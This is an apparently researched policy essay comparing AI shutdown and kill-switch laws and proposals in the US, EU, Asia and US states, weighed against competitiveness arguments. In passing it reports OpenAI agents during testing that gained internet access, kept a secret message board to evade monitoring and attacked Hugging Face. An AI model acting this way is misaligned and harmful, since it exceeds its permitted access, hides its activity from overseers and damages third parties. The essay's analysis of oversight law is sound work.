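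Companies made this case in early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its AI plans. According to IBTimes' *Trump's Call For AI Deregulation Gets Strong Backing From Big Tech*, OpenAI pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese model developed for a fraction of what American models cost, and asked for protection from "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Meta argued that open models were essential to beating China. Both companies stood to gain from lighter rules, so their argument should be checked, but that does not make it wrong. Vice President JD Vance had already told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

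In September 2026 Trump extended the argument against regulation in general to proposals to slow the whole industry. He told reporters on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared the fears about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he has called hoaxes, and accused the people who wanted brakes of trying to stop American progress. Unlike the proposals he was rejecting, a shutdown law would not slow development until something went wrong, so each premise of the argument needs to be tested again for shutdown laws.

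### Whether a rarely used power slows anyone

Some limits would clearly slow a country down. A pause stops work, and a compulsory review delays every product it covers. In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order to ask developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release. Brookings estimates that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by several months or more. A 90-day delay to every release could use up much of that lead, although companies could run their own tests during the same period.

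A shutdown law causes developers little delay in years when the government issues no order. In the nearest American precedent, the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June kept two of the company's models from full availability for 19 days. If a given developer had a one in ten chance each year of receiving an order of that length, the expected delay would be about two days a year, and the developer could continue training other models during the order. The one in ten figure is hypothetical, but even at five times that probability, the expected delay would be less than ten days a year.

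A duty to maintain a shutdown capability imposes a steadier cost on companies, which must build the controls, test them and train staff to use them. A careful developer needs to do much of this work anyway. OpenAI had to halt its own test runs in July, and would have benefited from halting them sooner.

The calculation leaves out the effects of fear. Investors might demand higher returns from a company that officials can shut down, and customers might choose a foreign supplier. Vague powers make this worse because a business cannot plan for an order without knowing what would justify it. A statute with narrow, published grounds should worry investors less than unpublished orders such as the one in June.

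So far, there is little sign that investors are frightened. Three months after that order, Anthropic's leaked stock market prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, two months after the Hugging Face attack. These valuations are the companies' ambitions, not prices investors had paid, and investors may have treated the June order as a one-off. Still, neither company acted as though the threat of government intervention had cut off its funding. The first premise is sound for pauses and long compulsory reviews, but weak for a narrow emergency power.

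### Whether rivals would hold back

Trump's account of China's position supports the second premise. Before he met President Xi Jinping on 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). But at the summit, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* contrasts his remarks with Trump's opposition to curbs. A summit speech is not a binding commitment, though Chinese regulators already have wide powers over AI services at home.

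According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), the US and Chinese governments each regard the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy. Game theory can model this standoff in two ways, each with a different remedy. In an assurance game, both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each races because it fears being the only one to hold back. Reliable information about the other side can then be enough to persuade them to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would most like to race while the other holds back, so information alone doesn't help, and only an agreement that both can verify and enforce will restrain them.

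Trump's remarks fit the prisoner's dilemma. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the summit. A Chinese official who heard this would have less reason to offer restraint, so the refusal to cooperate helps make the second premise true. The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Mint, which would help most in an assurance game.

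However, the rival's conduct matters much less for shutdown laws than for a superintelligence ban, which requires reciprocity because a single defector could defeat it. A country that stops its own malfunctioning agents protects its own companies, hospitals and research laboratories, even if it acts alone. OpenAI's engineers, for example, needed to regain control of their research cluster in July whatever Chinese developers were doing.

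### Whether falling behind is worse than the risk

Trump describes the contest as a race with no "second place". The Action Plan compares it to the space race and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". If a brief lead could bring a lasting military advantage, a government would have good reason to accept considerable danger to gain that lead.

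The economic version of this claim is doubtful. CFR argues that the United States and China will not necessarily gain the most from AI, even though they lead in frontier models, because growth also depends on other things. According to Brookings, China has designed its national programmes to bring AI into factories, hospitals and schools. A country can benefit from that kind of adoption with models that are a few months old.

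The military version of the competition argument is harder to dismiss, because a small advantage in hacking or weapons could matter in a war. But a model powerful enough to decide a conflict between great powers would also be more dangerous to its owner if it exceeded its instructions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, CityNews reports. Even if the odds are better than that, people who cite AI's power as a reason to compete should also count that power as a risk.

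Accidents can also make a country lose its lead. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led flight-control software to push their noses down. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing's direct costs came to roughly $20 billion, and its European rival Airbus overtook it as the largest planemaker. Fixing the software before the first crash would have cost a tiny fraction of that. The comparison with AI has limits, because American regulators had already certified the aircraft, and safety rules protect an industry only if regulators enforce them well.

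The AI incidents of 2026 were far less serious than an air crash, but the public has already reacted. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. Some of these voters were probably more concerned about electricity bills than rogue agents. A campaign group called Irreplaceable now wants to halt all frontier AI development. An incident that killed people could give that demand much wider support, and a halt would cost companies far more than a duty to maintain a stop control. The third premise is therefore too simple, because a country can also fall behind after an accident that a rule might have prevented.

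### What the American government has written

The Action Plan of July 2025 is the fullest US statement of this framing. In the introduction they signed, Trump advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" and describe global dominance in AI as the president's vision. When he launched the plan, Trump compared the industry to a beautiful baby that the country had to let thrive. "We can't stop it with foolish rules," he said, according to KIOS's *Trump says fewer regulations needed to win the AI race* (2025).

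The same advisers write that the government must monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in its research recommendations, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full. In them, the White House concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore proposes that a defence research agency fund work on understanding and controlling AI systems. It also wants agencies to add AI failures to their plans for responding to cyberattacks. But the plan creates no duty to keep a stop control and no power to order a shutdown, and it does not discuss systems that resist their operators.

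In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. It asked lawmakers to protect children, keep electricity prices down, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. According to an unreviewed machine summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it also opposed new regulatory bodies and called for federal law to override state laws. Neither that summary nor the Associated Press's list of the framework's requests includes a shutdown law.

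The framing then conflicted with new fears about hacking. Trump was due to sign the order on pre-release access in late May but pulled out at the last moment. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). PPC Land, a trade news site, cites a consultant who attributes the delay to industry pressure, including from Sacks, by then a former White House adviser.

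Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. It cuts the requested access from 90 days to about a month but still requires federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reports, and Anthropic called it a step towards strengthening American leadership. Officials did not publish the voluntary framework for carrying out the reviews. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to release it. Early access may help officials notice a dangerous model, but it gives them no means of stopping one.

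Trump's preferred safeguard is criminal law. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote on 24 September, meaning the Department of Justice. He has said the department would watch the industry and could intervene if necessary, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Says US, China Want To Leave AI Exactly Where It Is*. The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful. But prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and they need someone to charge, which they would not have had in the week after the July break-in.

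### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not systems beyond human ability, and he ordered agencies to adopt the term that day.

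The one-page document describes four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets them out in detail:

- Each company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks them again.
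- An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both groups of checkers.

The second and third layers address a weakness. In July OpenAI's managers failed to act on what an internal team had noticed weeks earlier, and a separate team with the authority to demand a fix might have prevented the attack. But the four layers contain no specific promise to keep a working off switch, to test one or to obey an order to use it. An auditor could ask a company to demonstrate a shutdown, and the company could refuse without breaking the accord.

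The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but the companies can withdraw. It has no common auditor or standard test, so each company can choose an evaluator and a method that suit it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. This matters for shutdown because both companies rent out data centres, and a developer may need its cloud provider's help to stop every copy of a model.

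The signatories did agree that laws or regulations could eventually include the same measures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, as Basu reports. Huang's remark at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned" reflects the argument that controls support growth.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow up the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and has 120 days to recommend what part the federal government should play in regulating AI. At its first meeting the group asked the president's science advisers to study several risks, including "model control and accountability", according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force'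 Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. The Action Plan had already recommended research on controlling AI systems, but mainly so that the government could rely on them for defence and other high-stakes work, whereas the new study is part of a review of regulation.

### The European Union, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates

The European Union already had a binding AI law when, according to IBTimes, European officials began to emphasise investment and innovation over safety after Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Union's digital laws. The Commission argued that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive, and estimated that the package could save them up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It also argued for delaying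 requirements because the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were not ready.

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The postponed duties include human oversight, under which the person in charge of a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. For the sake of competitiveness, the EU has thus delayed a shutdown requirement that was already law. But the Omnibus kept the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable of those models still lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess.

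Japan chose to promote AI from the start. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 describes AI as a foundation for economic development and as important to national security, and commits the government to making Japanese industry more competitive. The Act created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials may investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the Act contains no fines. The dangers it mentions are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright breaches, with no reference to loss of control or shutdown. A Japanese official facing a rogue system would therefore have to rely on persuasion or other laws.

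India's AI governance guidelines, published by its technology ministry in November 2025, include "innovation over restraint" as a guiding principle. The ministry concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being, because existing laws covered many of the risks. Unlike Japan's lawmakers, it lists loss of control among the risks, so its decision not to legislate can't be explained by unawareness of the danger. It recommends human oversight and a national database of AI incidents, but the guidelines are voluntary and give officials no power to order a stop.

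The United Arab Emirates shows how growth and independence can work against each other. Its national strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031, and in May 2025 it announced plans with the United States for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The project should attract investment and give the country computing power on its own soil. But the advanced chips come from American companies and need American export licences, so the Emirates will remain dependent on Washington. The country's 2024 AI charter calls for human oversight to correct errors and biases. The charter is a statement of principles, and neither it nor the strategy requires anyone to keep a stop control.

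### Governments that want growth and command

Governments that think highly of AI still differ on shutdown. India and the European Union both want growth and recognise loss of control as a risk, but only the EU has made a stop control compulsory for some systems. American policy has been even less consistent. Ten days after Trump signed the milder order in June, his Commerce Department restricted two of the country's most capable models.

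The Action Plan recommends a form of emergency power over data centres, in which the Pentagon would make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers during a national emergency. To honour such an agreement, a cloud company may have to suspend other customers' work at short notice, which is technically much the same as carrying out a shutdown order. The White House also wants to explore location checks on advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether the chips have reached a forbidden country. In both cases the administration accepts intrusive controls on the industry because they serve military strength or the contest with China.

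Governments that treat AI as a strategic asset also worry about who can disable the hardware it runs on. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. That July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors, and argued that adding them would create security vulnerabilities.

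Some people with a strong interest in growth now want the government to have formal power to halt AI. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. In Congress, more than two dozen House members have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. One of its chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

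## Laws that require a working stop control

In August 2024, nearly two years before the Hugging Face incident, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York, Montana and South Korea have since passed AI laws without such a requirement, and the European Union has postponed the one it enacted.

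### What California's SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, known as SB 1047. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a model. A full shutdown meant stopping all of the following:

- the training of the model
- the finished model, wherever the developer controlled it
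- every derivative the developer controlled, such as a plain copy, a lightly retrained version or a version combined with other software

The definition covered only the operation of the model, so the developer could keep the weights in storage.

The bill covered models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 calculations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model and had to be able to shut that down too. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the calculation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. A start-up that trained its own model for $20 million would have stayed outside the law however capable the model was.

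Because the duty began before training, it would have applied to models that a company never released, including OpenAI's research prototype if that model exceeded the thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI recognised too late that it should stop, a problem the bill's other requirements addressed more directly. The bill would have required developers to write a plan detailing when they would shut a model down, put senior staff in charge of following it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance.

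The bill placed a similar duty on operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as groups of connected machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 calculations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need about twelve days to reach 10^26 calculations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described this duty as covering machines used for training, but the final text also included machines running finished models. A cloud company could therefore have stopped a developer's model even if the developer had lost control of its own systems.

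The decision to shut down a model stayed with the companies. They had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but no official could order one directly. The attorney general could sue a company that broke the law and ask a court for an injunction. A developer could also be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that had just passed the cost threshold, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. But the fines applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If inspectors had found a model without an off switch before it caused or threatened harm, the attorney general would probably have had to rely on an injunction.

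### Copies outside the developer's control

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, criticised the shutdown duty in Fortune in August 2024. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloadable model if they feared that someone could later delete it.

The AI safety bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed would have required companies to be able to turn off only the models "they directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A developer that had published its model's weights would have had to be able to stop its own copies, but not copies run by others.

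The bill did not define control, however, so some cases would have been hard to settle. A developer may let a cloud company run its model on the cloud company's own machines and sell access to it, or license a copy to a bank that runs it in its own data centre. Whether the developer controls those copies could depend on the contract and on whether it kept a technical way to switch them off. A developer could therefore have reduced its shutdown duty by giving up that ability.

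Li had better reason to fear for open-weight models generally. SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care that derivatives, including those outside their control, did not pose such a risk. Since a developer cannot recall published weights, it would have had to judge before publication what strangers might do with them, and a cautious company might have decided not to publish. The bill dealt with uncontrollable copies mainly by discouraging companies from creating them, which is probably the only approach that could work.

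### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for imposing strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system.

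His objection about small models was fair, because the bill's fixed cost threshold would have permanently excluded cheap ones. But that is a reason to widen the bill, not to leave the largest models without a stop control in the meantime. His concern about basic functions is also weak when applied to shutdown, because a developer stops a whole model regardless of how customers use it.

Newsom's veto message does not mention shutdown. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against restricting innovation. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that California should leave the matter to the federal government. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he opposed kill switches in 2024, and his support for an emergency shutdown power in 2026 does not contradict the message.

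### What replaced shutdown in California and New York

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 calculations to define a frontier model, although Newsom had criticised that approach, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

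New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers, and signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both versions with the California texts.

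| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | None | None | None |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | No release | No release | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must state when the developer would shut down | Must describe safeguards and tests | Must describe the approach to incidents and other risks | Same topics as SB 53, but "in detail" |
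| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Annual outside audit | Required | None | None | None |
| Injunctions to enforce the safety duties | Yes | Yes | None provided | None provided |

Both states' laws dropped the shutdown duty, but a company can still take one on voluntarily. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used in-house evades the company's oversight. If the company promises in the framework to keep a tested shutdown procedure, breaking that promise can cost it up to $1 million per violation.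 The RAISE Act works the same way.

The framework requirement is a weak substitute for a shutdown duty because a company can leave shutdown out of its framework, or remove it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The frameworks Perez examined did not provide for halting a running model, so the state had little to enforce.

Officials could at least learn from incident reports when a stop might be needed, but SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The break-in at Hugging Face probably met neither test. Companies must also report a model's deception if the model uses it to evade monitoring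 and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that its agents' secret message board did not meet that standard.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report failed technical controls, and models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, whenever the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI staff noticed in late May that the agents had internet access. If that had met the bill's test, California's attorney general would have learned of it about six weeks before the attack. The attorney general's office might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI's managers did, but it could have asked why testing was continuing.

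Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence that future regulation will need without halting the development of a valuable technology. That was a reasonable plan in 2025, when lawmakers had few serious incidents to learn from. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) was more critical, finding that the law aligned only partially or vaguely with ten principles, including safety and accountability.

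### New York's lost ban on dangerous releases

The RAISE Act never contained a shutdown requirement. National Law Review listed the absence of a kill switch among several features that seemed designed to answer critics of SB 1047. But the version the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explained that a developer whose tests revealed such a risk would have to delay the release and reduce the risk.

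The ban might also have helped stop models already in service. The text defined deployment to include a company's own use of a model and its release to others, and the attorney general could seek an injunction. A court might therefore have ordered a company to stop deploying a model that proved dangerous after launch. That would have been slower than an emergency order, and a judge would have had to accept that continued use counted as deployment.

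The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), removed the ban and the injunctions. It also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Under one clause of the new text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This could be mistaken for a power to halt a model, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The filing may still be useful in an emergency, because each developer must name three people officials can contact.

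In May 2026, New York Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill that would direct a state office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks. Those standards could include a shutdown procedure, although the summary in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) does not mention one. The bill was still in committee at its last recorded action. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal duty to be able to shut down AI systems, similar to the one Newsom vetoed.

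### The stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring where and how people use an AI system. The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, classes a system as high-risk according to its purpose, such as ranking job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams or helping to control an electricity grid. AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts can also count as high-risk.

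Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and ignore or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping safely matters in medicine, where cutting a machine's power during treatment could hurt the patient. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple scoring tool may need less oversight than a surgical robot.

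The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build in the control or tell its customers how to set one up. The deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to use the control. This second requirement addresses the problem in the Boston escalator case. Either can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

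Suppose a recruiter notices that a program has begun to reject every applicant over 50. Article 14 should let her stop the program at once. If the program relies on a hosted frontier model, the model keeps serving the provider's other customers, because her stop button controls only her employer's hiring system. Stopping that system is enough for her purposes, since the harm comes from how her employer uses the model.

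A runaway agent is a different problem because it may do harm far from the task it was given. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while ranking applicants or running a power station, and the Act generally exempts research and testing that a company carries out before it puts a system on the market. Other rules, for general-purpose models, require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks but do not specify a stop control. The Commission also has a separate power to have a model withdrawn. Article 14 could still matter if an agent operating critical infrastructure got out of control, because an operator with a stop button might prevent real damage.

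Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed it. Most systems already on the market when it takes effect, in December 2027 or August 2028, will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. A hospital could keep using an older diagnostic system for years without the stop control that a new one would need.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's April 2025 law does not require an AI off switch, despite its reputation for doing so. Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* says that companies must create a shutdown mechanism and review their risk management every year. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Both descriptions match the bill as Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it.

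That first version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), applied to critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by AI. The operator had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. A water company that let AI run its pumps, for example, would have needed a way for its staff to take over, and would have had to test every year whether it could keep the water flowing without the AI. The duty was narrow but well designed, because it required both an off switch and the fallback that makes one safe to use.

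Zolnikov then asked for the change himself. An amendment under his name in the Montana Legislature's records replaces "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passing the bill.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as enacted, requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The operator can write the policy after putting the system into service, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The act sets no deadline, requires no testing and contains no penalty. It applies only to AI that makes or strongly influences a "consequential decision", a term it does not define. An operator might include a shutdown procedure in its policy,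 since the recognised standards deal with risk, but the act does not require one.

The rest of the law may make a future shutdown rule harder to pass. State and local authorities may restrict the lawful use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Zolnikov's original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as such an interest, but the enacted law lists the risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so Montana could still defend a shutdown rule in court, though without its easiest argument. The act does not restrict the federal government.

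The Mackinac Center, which supports these laws, names Ohio, New Hampshire and South Carolina as other states with bills in 2026. The title of the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* mentions risk management policies for infrastructure, as Montana's final text does, but not shutdown.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets safety duties for systems trained with more computing power than a threshold set by government decree. The main threshold is 10^26 calculations. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

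The act does not require a stop control, although a company could hardly respond well to a serious incident without some way to stop its model. A company could try to comply with a plan for filtering outputs or warning users instead. Article 34 separately requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. This requirement is similar to the EU's Article 14 but does not explicitly mention a stop button.

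The minister for science can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to end or correct them. The order applies to the breach rather than the model, so a company that failed to assess its risks might only have to carry out the assessment. It might have to suspend the service if it had no other way to comply. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would matter far less to a frontier developer than the damage to its reputation. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

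### The laws compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Nothing specified" means the law does not require a stop control, although a company may choose to have one.

| Law | Who must act | What must be stoppable | Who decides to stop | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models; operators of large computing clusters | Training runs, and models and derivatives the developer controls; customers' machines in the cluster | The developer or cluster operator | Developers: 10% of training compute cost, then 30%. Cluster operators: $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |
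| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing specified | The developer | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing specified | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The high-risk system while in use | The person assigned to oversee it | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
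| Montana Right to Compute Act | Operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI | Nothing specified | The operator | None | In force since April 2025 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Companies responsible for high-compute or high-impact AI | Nothing specified | The company; the minister can order it to end a breach | 30 million won | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

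## The US bill to let the federal government order a shutdown

The bill Newsom vetoed would have left the decision to stop a model with its developer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let a federal official make that decision too. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would add a single section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, giving the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks.

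### Which companies the bill covers

An AI system falls under the bill if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company has to comply if it meets all of these conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to third parties through a hosted service, an API or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

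Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

In an interview in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that the first condition goes further than the state laws by covering companies that build products on someone else's model. She expects the revenue condition to exempt ordinary businesses that only use ChatGPT or Gemini. A large seller of coding assistants might still have to comply, although it could switch off only its own product, not the underlying model.

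The revenue condition is based on the previous year's revenue, so in an industry that grows this fast, the law could be slow to cover a large company. A company that earned $100 million from its models in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would be exempt until January 2028. Read literally, the condition might even exempt each new model, because a model released this spring earned nothing last year. A court would probably add up a company's revenue from all its large models, but the wording is open to dispute.

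The bill also doesn't specify which date's cloud prices to use when calculating the cost of training a model. If prices fell by 40%, the computing cost for a model would drop from $150 million to $90 million, and the law might no longer cover it even though it would be just as dangerous.

CISA could correct these faults when it updates the definitions of covered companies and systems, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would consider the burden on small businesses, the national-security capabilities at stake and how developers release their model weights. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would also decide which security incidents count. However, the bill's text does not expressly let the agency redefine them, so Congress would have to correct any mistakes in that definition.

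### What companies would have to build and report

A covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not define a shutdown and, unlike SB 1047, does not mention training runs.

A separate clause covers milder measures, such as throttling, which CISA must consider requiring but may decide not to. The bill requires any order to be proportionate, which a court could test, but it does not require officials to try a restriction first. It is therefore looser than the description in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". If CISA left throttling out of its rules, a company could comply with the law and still be unable to throttle its model when the order came.

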